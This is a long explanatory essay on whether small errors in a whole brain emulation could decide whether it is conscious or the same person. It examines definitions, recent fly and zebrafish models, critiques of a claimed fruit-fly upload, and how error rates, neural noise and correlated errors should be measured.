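# Does the error rate of a brain emulation matter in principle?

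## What a neural-network emulation of a brain is, and what the dispute is about

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would copy a particular brain into software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic plan, which is to scan a brain's structure in detail and then build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has yet done this for any animal, but the idea has become a test case in the philosophy of mind. A software copy of a brain will always contain some error, and part of the debate is about whether a small enough error could make the difference between a system that has experiences and one that has none.

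An emulation, in this literature, is more than a simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, seen from outside. An emulation also reproduces the internal causal workings behind the behaviour, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom give the distinction a mathematical form. Let a brain have a state x(t) at time t. A rule f takes that state and the input I to the next state, and a rule g turns the state into output:

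x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X and its own update rule F simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, once the model's states are matched one-to-one with the brain's. The definition therefore includes a tolerance but doesn't specify its size. Sandberg and Bostrom expect even a good emulation to diverge from its original in detail, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic. They require only that it stay within the range of what the original might have done.

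*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

### Three kinds of emulation

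The simplest kind starts from a connectome, a map of all the connections in a nervous system, which modellers treat as a very large table giving the number of synapses from each neuron to every other. The modeller represents each neuron with a simple artificial one, usually a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up incoming current, lets some of it drain away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes how Philip Shiu and colleagues did this for the fruit fly in 2024. They gave every neuron the same threshold, time constant and delay, and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by one constant, which they tuned by trial and error. That was nearly the whole model, and it worked better than one might expect. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that when the team switched on the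 sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the wiring in patterns that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. He adds that the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain, and that the model did not fly, learn or court. Flies are also a favourable case. Mineault notes that their brains are wired much alike from one animal to the next, and that wiring drives function more in a fly than in mammalian cortex, where learning plays a larger part.

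A per-neuron network replaces the crude unit with a trained artificial neural network, which learns how a real neuron turns input into voltage and spikes. In *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one such network for each of three types of human inhibitory neuron. A few measured features, such as how often a cell fires under a standard current, specify which cell of the type the network should imitate. The network runs up to 3,640 times faster than the detailed biophysical simulator that supplied its training data. On new input currents, its voltage differed from the simulator's by 1.7 to 2.7 per cent, depending on cell type. The simulator differed from recordings of the living cells by 13 to 24 per cent on the same measure, so most of the network's error relative to the living cells comes from the simulator.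 Ghafourpour and colleagues advise some caution about the comparison with living cells because they had only one or two recordings per cell. The test inputs were also constant currents injected into single cells, which are far simpler than the input a neuron receives from thousands of others in a working brain. Excitatory human neurons may be even harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of every depth tried were less accurate at copying a model of a human pyramidal cell than a model of a rat one. It attributes this to the human cell's larger branching tree and more sharply nonlinear synapses.

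The remaining kind is a whole-brain predictor, a single network trained on recordings of a brain's activity to predict what comes next. No part of the network has to correspond to a neuron. In *ZAPBench* (2025), Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues recorded 71,721 neurons in a larval zebrafish for two hours while the fish responded to moving patterns, and asked modellers to predict activity up to half a minute ahead. The first trained models generally beat naive baselines, such as a neuron's own recent average, but had much room for improvement. The microscope took a little under a second per frame and measured calcium, not voltage, so even a model with a perfect score would not predict individual spikes. Human data are coarser still. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) presents TRIBE v2, a network that predicts brain-scanner responses to video,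 sound and text. The paper acknowledges that such scans miss the millisecond firing of neurons and that the model treats the brain as a passive observer that produces no behaviour.

It is doubtful whether a whole-brain predictor counts as an emulation. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition it is a simulation unless its learned dynamics happen to match the brain's, and nothing in the training guarantees that. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) makes a related criticism of TRIBE v2, which does not directly explain how receptors, wiring or the balance of excitation and inhibition generate the activity it predicts. Mitelut (2024), however, conjectures in *A theory of neural emulators* that a network trained only to predict neural activity and behaviour could, given enough sufficiently fine-grained data, share the conscious states of the animal it models. His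 evidence is that surgeons can produce emotions, images and even an urge to act by passing current into the brain of an awake patient. He infers that a conscious state depends on the pattern of activity and not on how the brain arrived at it. But the current enters a living brain, whose own neurons and synapses produce the activity that follows, so the operations show that an outside cause can start an experience, not that a system without the brain's causal structure could have one.

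### How far the work had come by 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the wiring, plasticity (the way connections change with experience) and neuromodulation (chemical signalling that alters how whole circuits respond). They call a model an emulation only if it reaches a minimum standard. They treat how well it then predicts the real brain as a separate measurement, called faithfulness. When they scored existing models on a longer list of ten dimensions, none did well on all ten.

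Data are scarcer than computing power. Complete connectomes exist for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest volume of human brain imaged at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and as of September 2025 people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. No team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but Mineault points out that it omits other information a model needs, namely how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes, and the cells' electrical properties.

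The release of a new fly connectome, which includes the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, prompted many public demonstrations in September 2026 in which virtual flies appeared to play video games. Mineault found that most of them did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of its visual input. He concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. However, Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that the company Eon Systems claims to have a whole-brain emulation with a simulated body.

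Simulations have reached the size of a human brain but are far from accurate. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ran 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons with 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. Scans supplied the approximate number of neurons in each small block of tissue and the likelihood of connections between blocks. The program then drew the strength and delay of each synapse from a bell curve. To save memory, it regenerated the synapses from a random-number generator whenever a neuron fired instead of storing them. No synapse in the model corresponds to a particular synapse in a real brain, and none changes with experience. The physicist Thomas Nowotny, quoted in Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, says researchers can match the brain's size in a simulation but cannot simulate the brain itself. *Stanford initiative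 aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new recordings, along with doubts about whether it is feasible.

A philosopher who asks about a human emulation with a one per cent error is therefore describing an imaginary machine and asking what would follow if someone built it.

### Consciousness, function and living tissue

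A system is "conscious" here if there is something it is like to be that system, which is the sense the philosopher Thomas Nagel made standard. A person with a toothache is conscious in this sense, and a brick presumably is not. The word does not mean awake, intelligent, or able to report on oneself. An emulation might pass every behavioural test and it could still be an open question whether it is conscious.

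Functionalism is the view that what makes something a particular mental state is its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, pain is roughly the state that bodily damage causes and that in turn causes distress and attempts to make it stop. The material does not matter as long as something plays the role. A functional isomorph of a brain is a system, possibly made of silicon, whose parts have the same causal relations to one another, to inputs and to outputs as the brain's parts have.

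David Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance applies this idea to experience. It holds that if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same kind. Chalmers thinks a law of nature ties consciousness to functional organisation, not that the two are identical, so one can accept the principle without being a functionalist in the usual sense.

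John Searle's biological naturalism holds that consciousness depends on properties of living tissue and not on functional organisation alone. Searle thought that simulating a brain no more produces experience than simulating a storm makes anyone wet. He allowed that some other material might have the same causal powers as neurons, but he thought that running the right program would not be enough to confer them.

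Taken strictly, organisational invariance does not apply to any emulation that anyone is likely to build. It concerns systems with the *same* organisation, and a real emulation will have a fidelity gap, a difference from the brain on some stated measure. Concluding that a slightly inaccurate emulation is conscious therefore requires a further premise, that nearly the same organisation is enough. The argument for a whole-brain predictor requires more than that, because quite different internal arrangements can produce the same output, so even flawless predictions would not make it an isomorph. For a convinced biological naturalist, the gap is irrelevant, since even an emulation with no error would lack experience. The dispute about error rates is mainly among people who think that functional organisation could suffice, or who are unsure.

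### The dispute in four moves

A defender of emulation first argues that if an exact functional copy of a brain would be conscious, a copy with a tiny error should be too, because the difference seems too small to determine whether there is a mind.

The critic replies that an error can be small on one measure and large on another. An error rate computed from spikes does not directly measure receptors, ion channels and signalling molecules, and consciousness may depend on exactly these. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) argue that wiring without molecular data is not enough to predict how a circuit will behave, and that the paired measurements needed to learn the connection do not yet exist at scale. But their argument is about prediction, and a molecule could matter for predicting a neuron's firing without mattering to experience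 beyond its effect on firing.

The defender then points out that people remain conscious as they age, even though they lose neurons, so a brain can evidently change somewhat without losing consciousness.

Finally the critic asks about the middle. A hopelessly inaccurate emulation is presumably not conscious, and an excellent one supposedly is. Something must be said of a half-accurate emulation, complete and with all its parts working, but each of them only moderately accurate. Perhaps its experience is dim, or perhaps it is a borderline case, neither clearly conscious nor clearly not, and neither answer is comfortable. (Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument also turns on a middle case, but there the replacement parts work perfectly and only some of the neurons have gone.)

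### Three questions

People who ask whether the error matters may be asking whether the emulation is conscious, whether its experience is the same as the original's, or whether it is the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom draw part of this distinction by calling a brain emulator a "mind emulation" if it is accurate enough to produce the experiential effects of a mind, and a "person emulation" if it emulates a particular mind.

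These questions can have different answers. An emulation with a fault in its visual system might be conscious but see reds as duller than the original did. A perfect emulation might run while the original is still alive. Their experiences could be exactly alike at the start, but there would be two of them, and many philosophers deny that both could be the person who existed before the emulation was made. A person's experience can also change without her becoming someone else, as when a woman loses her sense of smell after an illness. An emulation error that scrambled her childhood memories might leave her capacity for experience intact but considerably weaken the case for calling her the same person.

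An amount of error that is harmless for one of these purposes may be serious for another, so evidence has to be matched to the specific claim. In the comparison with ageing, for example, a person of eighty is plainly conscious despite whatever losses her brain has suffered, but this does not show that coffee tastes the same to her as it did at twenty.

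## What an error rate measures

The claim that an emulation is 99 per cent accurate has no definite meaning unless it specifies what was measured and how it was scored. Consider a neuron that fires once a second. A researcher divides each second into a thousand one-millisecond bins and counts the bins in which a model's output matches the neuron's, with a spike in both or in neither. A model that never fires matches in 999 bins, so it scores 99.9 per cent. A model that produces every spike two milliseconds late is wrong in two bins, the one where the spike belonged and the one where it appeared, so it scores 99.8 per cent. If the researcher counted spikes per second instead, the model that never fires would be wrong every time, while the late model would almost always be right.

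For any rare event, in neurons or elsewhere, the prediction "it won't happen" is nearly always right. A percentage of correct answers therefore means little until one knows what making that prediction every time would have scored.

### From single spikes to behaviour

Spike timing is the obvious thing to measure in a single cell, because spikes are the main signal that most neurons send one another. This measure does not suit every nervous system, since most neurons in the worm *C. elegans* do not fire spikes. Membrane voltage contains more detail, including what the cell does between spikes. But a model can get the voltage wrong without adding, removing or shifting a spike, and that error may not affect any other cell.

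Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, used both measures on one neuron. The thesis includes work he published with Idan Segev and Michael London in 2021, which became the standard example of a deep network imitating a cortical cell. They simulated a large neuron from a rat's cortex in detail, with random input arriving at synapses all over its branches, and generated more than 200 hours of activity. They then trained networks to predict, from recent input, whether the cell was firing in a given millisecond and what its voltage was. The first network to fit well had seven layers and used the last 153 milliseconds of input. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, synaptic receptors whose current depends on the voltage around them. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a network with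 a single hidden layer did about as well.

For spikes, the researchers avoided the silent-neuron problem by using a score called the area under the curve. It is the chance that the network rates a randomly chosen bin with a spike higher than a randomly chosen bin without one. A model that rates all bins alike scores 0.5, and theirs scored 0.9911. This is a very good result, but it does not mean that the network got 99 per cent of spikes right. Turning ratings into spikes requires a cut-off, and some empty bins will pass it. If only 0.2 per cent of them do, the neuron that fires once a second will still have about two false spikes for every true one.

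The voltage score is just as easy to misread. The network's typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.71 millivolts, and it accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variance. These figures imply that the cell's voltage normally strayed about 3 millivolts from its average, so a typical error was nearly a quarter of a typical fluctuation. It would be fair to describe the same fit as 95 per cent accurate or as 23 per cent off. The spike and voltage scores can also rank imitations differently. Beniaguev had first copied a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the crude unit used in the fly model, with a network that had one hidden unit. That copy did better on spikes than the copy of the complicated cell, scoring 0.9973, but much worse on voltage, where it accounted for 79.8 per cent of the variance.

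Other groups have since built networks of this kind for human neurons. Ghafourpour and colleagues also checked theirs against recordings from living cells, a step missing from the 2021 work.

Scoring a whole network requires other measures. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, suggest comparing how much the neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes are distributed, how strongly cells' activity is correlated, and how the network responds to stimulation. Statistics like these can be right even if every neuron is wrong. For example, randomly shuffling activity so that each neuron receives another's would leave the distribution of firing rates across the brain unchanged. Population measures can also reveal faults that are invisible in single cells. Linssen and Koene mention that a simulation whose time steps are too long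 can make neurons fire in synchrony when they should not.

The level above networks is behaviour, which for a person includes memory, language and reasoning. Linssen and Koene point out that an emulation should get the same test results as the original, even if those results are poor, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic. They also report that there is no agreed set of tests or pass mark, and they regard even a comprehensive set as necessary but not sufficient.

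Tests on new situations are harder to pass by memorising. A complete record of a person's replies over the past year would reproduce that year perfectly but could not answer a question nobody asked her that year. Linssen and Koene expect models that copy a brain's mechanisms to do better on unfamiliar inputs than models fitted only to its outputs, which is one practical reason to want an emulation and not just a simulation. Beniaguev reports that his network performed well on inputs far outside its training data. The number of possible new situations is unlimited, though, so such a score always depends on which ones the tester thought of.

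### Byrnes's transistor

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in an online debate that percentages have a more basic problem. A transistor is a complicated physical object, and a full model of one requires many messy equations. But to understand a computer chip, one can treat each transistor as a switch that is either on or off. This model describes the physical object terribly and gets the effects of temperature, for instance, completely wrong, but it is accurate in the one respect that matters to how the chip works.

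Byrnes thinks that each neuron does something useful for the brain's algorithm, and that the useful part is a tiny fraction of everything that happens in the cell. He argues that "P% accurate" is undefined until we know what that part is, and that we cannot find out by studying a neuron by itself, just as we could not learn what a transistor does in a chip by studying a lone transistor. He adds that people survive the death of individual neurons, even though a dead neuron is a 0 per cent accurate model of a live one. To emulate a brain, he would first work out the brain's algorithm, then use a scan to supply the settings that differ from person to person. The software would not need a separate part for each neuron.

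The person he was debating, who wanted to build better neuron models, accepted that no single percentage suits every purpose but still thought that models should first have to match recordings. Suppose a laboratory grows a clump of about ten neurons and can measure every voltage in it, but cannot reproduce its activity with simple model neurons. The cause might be the neuron models, the learning rules or something else. Matching the electrical behaviour of so few cells should be fairly easy, and it would rule out one possible cause of failure before anyone tried something larger.

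Byrnes replied that such a clump is like a heap of transistors and other components shaken in a bowl and soldered wherever they touch. The switch model would fail on the heap because the transistors would be working under conditions that never arise in a chip, but that would not make it a bad model for chips. He concluded that success with the clump is neither necessary nor sufficient for a neuron model to be good enough. His opponent answered that someone who had measured how each component behaves could still predict the voltages in the heap.

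Byrnes seems right about what the percentage means, and his opponent conceded the point. The opponent has a better case about what to do in the meantime. Engineers know that modeling a transistor as a switch is good enough because they designed chips so that only on and off matter. Nobody has a list of what a neuron model can safely leave out. A model that closely matches recordings over a wide range of realistic inputs will probably capture the useful part, whatever it is, along with a lot of irrelevant detail.

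Consciousness makes it even harder to choose a measure. Byrnes's standard is what the neuron contributes to the brain's algorithm. This is the right standard for anyone who thinks running the algorithm is enough for experience, but not for a biological naturalist.

### The fly that was "91 per cent accurate"

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked around a sandpit, groomed itself and fed, beside a display of flickering neurons. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) then announced for the company that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". He said this required only the connectome, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the leaky integrate-and-fire rule.

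Andregg does not explain how the figure was calculated, but it matches one in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), which he credits for the neuron model. The paper's first author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon. The paper compares 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91 per cent of the predictions were correct. Most concerned particular types of neuron, such as whether a cell responds to sugar or whether silencing it makes a fly less willing to drink. The model had no body at the time, so the 91 per cent cannot measure anything the fly in the video did.

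A large part of the 164 came from one experiment. Shiu and colleagues used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. The model had predicted an extension for 11 types, and 10 of those produced one. It had predicted none for the other 95, but 4 of those produced one. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, which may be why *the first multi behavior brain upload*, published by Human Progress, puts its accuracy at 95 per cent. But only 14 of the 106 types made the fly extend its proboscis, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been right about the other 92, or 87 per cent, for the same reason that the silent neuron scores well. Shiu and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and report that without this experiment the overall figure falls to 84 per cent.

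The model still did much better than the lazy guess, which would have found none of the 14. Its success also depended on the fly's actual wiring. When Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in one run out of a hundred. The model also made a new prediction about a little-understood group of taste neurons, which earlier work had suggested attract flies to low levels of salt. It predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding except when the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both parts of the prediction.

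The model's mistakes were systematic. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so activating an inhibitory neuron alone has no effect because there is no activity to inhibit. The model was wrong about two such cell types in the proboscis experiment. It was also wrong about a type that appears to communicate by neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model omits. A score of 91 per cent could result from small independent faults or from the complete absence of one kind of signalling, which would be very different defects in an emulation.

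Most of what viewers admired in the video came from outside the brain model. When the virtual fly touched sugar or gathered dust, the program switched on the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then ran for 15 milliseconds, and the program read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons that normally carry commands from the brain to the body. It translated that activity into instructions such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom". A separate body model, which already contained routines for walking and grooming, produced the movements. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. The flickering display came from a third model, which simulated the visual system and had little influence on the fly's behaviour. Eon was open about much of this. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*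 (2026), posted two days after the announcement, calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress".

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body model with built-in routines hides the errors of whatever controls it, because the routines turn even a badly timed signal from the brain model into a proper step. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at any moment. A few lines of code telling the fly to groom when dusty, feed when touching sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

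Andregg replied to such criticism by telling The Verge that there are different levels of uploading, which would allow the fly to count as a partial upload. Critics answered that by this standard any brain model that uses some anatomical data is a partial upload, including the 2024 model before Eon gave it a body, and that people could no longer tell from the term what has been achieved. Shiu described the fly more cautiously than the announcement did. He told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that it was not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

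Accuracy comes in degrees, so the idea of a partial upload makes sense. But anyone who claims one should say which parts of the animal the model copies and how closely, and neither is clear from "91% behavior accuracy". The vagueness matters because Andregg also called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and said that Eon takes seriously the possibility that it has experiences. The 91 per cent figure is no evidence of experience, even on a functionalist view, because it measures how well a simplified model predicts the role of certain neurons in feeding and grooming, not how much of the fly's functional organisation the model shares.

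### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington showed in *The digital sphinx* how little realistic movement can reveal about the brain model behind it. They connected a model of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, to a simulated fly. The worm has no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than the worm has neurons in total. The researchers randomly assigned signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They placed an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs, and trained it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to reproduce the leg movements of real flies. They did not change the worm's own connections.

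The resulting creature walked very much like a fly. Brunton and colleagues call it scientifically meaningless. They argue that all the learning took place in the added network, so the worm model only supplied a rich enough stream of changing activity, and a randomly connected network would have worked as well. The sphinx resembles a fly closely by any measure of walking, even though no part of its nervous system corresponds to any part of a fly's.

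*eLife* published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 with three reviews. The editors judged the evidence for its basic claim solid, but the reviewers wanted more evidence. One noted that Brunton and colleagues had not tried a random network, and asked them to test one or to shuffle the worm's connections and see whether the fly still walked. Without that test, the claim that the worm's wiring made no difference is a plausible guess. Two reviewers wondered whether the wiring might have mattered. Worms move by rhythmic bending, and simple rhythm-generating circuits are thought to drive a fly's walking, so the added network may have supplied a real biological rhythm. If so, the method might not work for less repetitive behaviour, such as navigating by sight.

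Brunton and colleagues knew from the start that their model was wrong, because they had built it from the wrong animal. The third reviewer asked the hardest question: if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly, could anyone have told from the trained model whether it was meaningful? Shuffling the wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did, partly answers this. It shows whether the wiring contributes to the result, but not whether the model's neurons do what the real ones do. To test that, the Carboncopies Foundation proposes comparing the internal activity of the model and the animal directly, both when the animal is performing a task and when it isn't.

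### One step ahead, or running alone

Even a direct comparison of internal activity can give two very different error rates. In the notation of Sandberg and Bostrom, with f for the brain's rule and F for the model's, the one-step error is the mistake the model makes when it starts from the brain's true state:

ε = F(I, x(t)) − f(I, x(t))

After each prediction, the tester replaces the model's answer with the brain's true state before asking for the next prediction, so errors never build up. An emulation running alone starts each step from its own previous state, including any errors in it.

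A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the emulation starts with a perfect match, makes the same small error ε at every step, and multiplies any existing gap by a factor a. After n steps the gap is

D(n) = ε(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

If a is 0.9, old errors fade and the gap never exceeds ten times ε, however long the emulation runs. If a is 1, the gap after a hundred steps is a hundred times ε. With a at 1.1, the gap after a hundred steps would be about 138,000 times ε if voltages and firing rates could grow without limit. The one-step error ε is the same in all three cases, so the size of the gap depends on whether the system damps small differences or, like a chaotic network, amplifies them.

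Beniaguev's scores are of the corrected kind, because his network always received the cell's true input. In an emulation built from such networks, each would receive its input from other networks, including their errors, so we can't infer from a score of 0.9911 for a single neuron how a billion of them would behave together. The zebrafish benchmark of Lueckmann and colleagues comes closer to a test of running alone, since models must predict half a minute of activity without further recordings.

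Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for an emulation running alone is that it stays within the range of what the original might have done, even if it doesn't match the original moment by moment. A fair test would therefore compare the difference between the emulation and the brain with the difference between two runs of the same brain from the same starting state. Nobody can return a brain to an earlier state, so a tester would have to estimate the second difference from how much the brain's responses vary when the same stimulus is repeated.

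In Greg Egan's short story "Learning to Be Me" (1990), everyone has a small computer, called the jewel, implanted in the head. The jewel receives the same sensory signals as the brain, and a training mechanism adjusts it to make its outputs match the brain's. At some point, usually in early adulthood, the owner has surgeons connect the jewel to the body and remove the brain. By then the jewel may have agreed with the brain almost perfectly for years, but the mechanism was there to correct it the whole time. After the operation the jewel runs without correction, and it can last for a billion years.

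The narrator's training mechanism breaks down two months before his operation. He finds that he can no longer move his body and concludes that he is the jewel, whose thoughts have begun to differ from those of the brain that still controls it. Egan assumes that the jewel is conscious, so the story is not evidence about whether it would be. But it suggests that a cautious owner should ask for a trial before agreeing to the operation. Someone would switch off the training mechanism for some weeks, leave the brain in charge, and record how far the two diverged.

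## How much error a brain absorbs

Even an excellent copy would diverge from its brain in such a trial, because a living brain is noisy. Ion channels, the molecular pores that let current through a neuron's membrane, open and close partly at random, which slightly shifts the timing of spikes. Synapses are even less reliable. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020) note in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* that a spike reaching a synapse usually fails to release any neurotransmitter, and that when it does release some, the size of the response varies a lot.

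When experimenters repeatedly inject the same fluctuating current into an isolated neuron, it fires at the same times to within about a millisecond. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* (2013) suggests that the brain can often overcome unreliable synapses, because they mostly fail independently and each neuron adds up the input from many of them.

In a living animal, however, the same picture or touch produces a different train of spikes each time. Researchers disagree about how much of this variation is noise. According to *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), a substantial part could come from things the experimenter can't see, such as input from elsewhere in the brain, but there are good reasons to think that much of it carries no signal. The amount of noise also varies across the brain. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (2015),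 Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues recorded from mice feeling objects with their whiskers. The responses to touch varied less than they would have if spikes came at random around an average rate, and often as little as mathematically possible given that neurons fire only whole spikes.

### One extra spike

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, estimated the effect of one extra spike from a neuron in a rat's cortex. They recorded from 40 neurons in the area that processes whisker touch, in anaesthetised rats. They injected tiny pulses of current that resembled synaptic input and measured how much each pulse raised the chance of a spike. Using published measurements of synaptic strength, they calculated that input from one other neuron raises that chance by about 0.019. A cortical neuron connects to roughly 1,500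 others, so one extra spike should cause about 0.019 × 1,500, or 28, extra spikes among those neurons. The researchers did not count these spikes directly, and the estimate has a large margin of error, at plus or minus 13.

If each of those spikes caused another 28, there would be 17 million extra spikes after five rounds. In practice the growth levels off because the extra spikes also excite inhibitory neurons, which prevent other spikes. Before long the extra and missing spikes largely cancel out. Total activity stays about the same, but different neurons fire at different times.

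London and colleagues checked the calculation by triggering single spikes in ten neurons, 13,000 times in all, while recording from nearby cells. They had predicted that each spike would briefly raise the firing rate of a neighbouring neuron by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second. The measured increase was 0.03 to 0.065.

An emulation that gets a single spike wrong will soon have a different pattern of spikes from the original. The same would happen to the brain itself if someone could return it to an earlier state and run it again. One synapse that released neurotransmitter the first time and failed to the second time would be enough to cause the difference.

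The rat experiments suggest that small differences in cortex grow very quickly in the exact pattern of spikes but need not grow in the average activity of large groups of neurons. Similarly, two runs of a weather model with slightly different starting points will produce different storms next July, but in both runs July will be warmer than January. This behavior differs from the only two outcomes that one commenter in an online discussion of emulation thought likely. The commenter supposed that either small errors would compound until the emulation was obviously inhuman, perhaps within minutes, or feedback would suppress them and nobody could tell the emulation from the original.

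London and colleagues concluded that cortex probably carries most of its information in average firing rates across many neurons, because the exact timing of spikes is too easily disturbed. They also argued that an extra spike changes the pattern of activity, but that nobody could tell from the new pattern which spike caused the change. If they are right, an emulation should be able to tolerate some stray spikes, because the brain's code already tolerates its own.

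More recent evidence complicates the second claim. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used light to add a few spikes to single neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice while imaging 100 to 300 neighbours. About 15 per cent of the neighbours fired more within 132 milliseconds, and fewer than 1 per cent fired less. A computer program correctly identified the stimulated neuron from its neighbours' activity about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 25 per cent for guessing.

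The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ribeiro and colleagues usually added several spikes in quick succession, and the program did no better than chance soon after the stimulation ended. But for about a tenth of a second, a few spikes in one cell left a recognisable trace across the network. An emulation with the right average firing rates but the wrong connections between particular cells might not reproduce such traces.

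### Judging an emulation by the brain's own noise

An emulation should therefore differ from the brain no more than the brain itself varies. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, compares the problem to copying a slot machine. If the copy gave the same result as the original on every pull, its owner could predict the original's next result, and the pair would lose the unpredictability that matters in a slot machine. A copy that produced its own random results at the same odds might be more faithful.

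To make the standard precise, suppose a neuron's response to a certain picture has a variance of σ² over many viewings. If the responses are independent, the squared difference between two of them will average 2σ². Now suppose the emulation's response has a variance of s² and an average that is too high or too low by b. The squared difference between a response from the brain and one from the emulation will average

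σ² + s² + b²

The emulation meets the standard if this is no more than 2σ², which means that s² + b² must be no more than σ².

The average squared difference between an emulation's responses and the brain's is a poor test. Take a neuron that fires 10 spikes on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A perfect emulation would score 18, with 9 from the neuron's variance and 9 from its own. An emulation that fired exactly 13 spikes every time would also score 18, with 9 from the neuron's variance and 9 from being 3 spikes above the neuron's average. The tester should therefore compare the averages and the spread separately, or better still, compare how often each response occurs.

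Another difficulty is that some of the brain's apparent noise may be signal. Suppose a neuron responds more strongly when an animal is alert. A tester who doesn't keep track of alertness will count the difference as noise and allow the emulation the same amount of error. An emulation that doesn't model alertness could then pass, even though it leaves out something the brain reliably does.

An emulation can also match a network's statistics without reproducing what the network does. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* (2011) describes a model network that adds up incoming evidence and remembers the result. Its output neurons have no randomness of their own, but their spikes look random. The gaps between spikes have almost the distribution that chance would produce, and the correlation between any two neurons is never more than 0.001. If each neuron were replaced with a random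 generator that fires at the same average rate, the generators would match these statistics closely. But they would have no connections to one another, so they could not add up new evidence or remember it.

A tester can detect this kind of failure by giving the emulation new inputs, or by disturbing some of its neurons and checking whether the others react as they would in the brain. Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment could serve as such a test. The random generators would fail it, because adding spikes to one would have no effect on the rest.

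### Errors that average out and errors that add up

Whether an error matters depends on its size and on how it is shared among neurons. Suppose the errors of N neurons each have a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. If another cell responds to the average of all N neurons, the variance of the error in that average is the sum of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by N². This simplifies to

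σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The second term in the brackets shrinks as the number of neurons grows, but the first stays the same however many there are.

Suppose a brain has N = 10,000 neurons, and each neuron's error has a standard deviation of σ = 1. If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the standard deviation of their average is 0.01. If the correlation between them is just ρ = 0.01, it is about 0.10, the same as for 99 neurons with independent errors. A larger brain would help little. With ten billion neurons, the standard deviation of the average would be almost zero if the errors were independent, but still 0.10 if ρ were 0.01.

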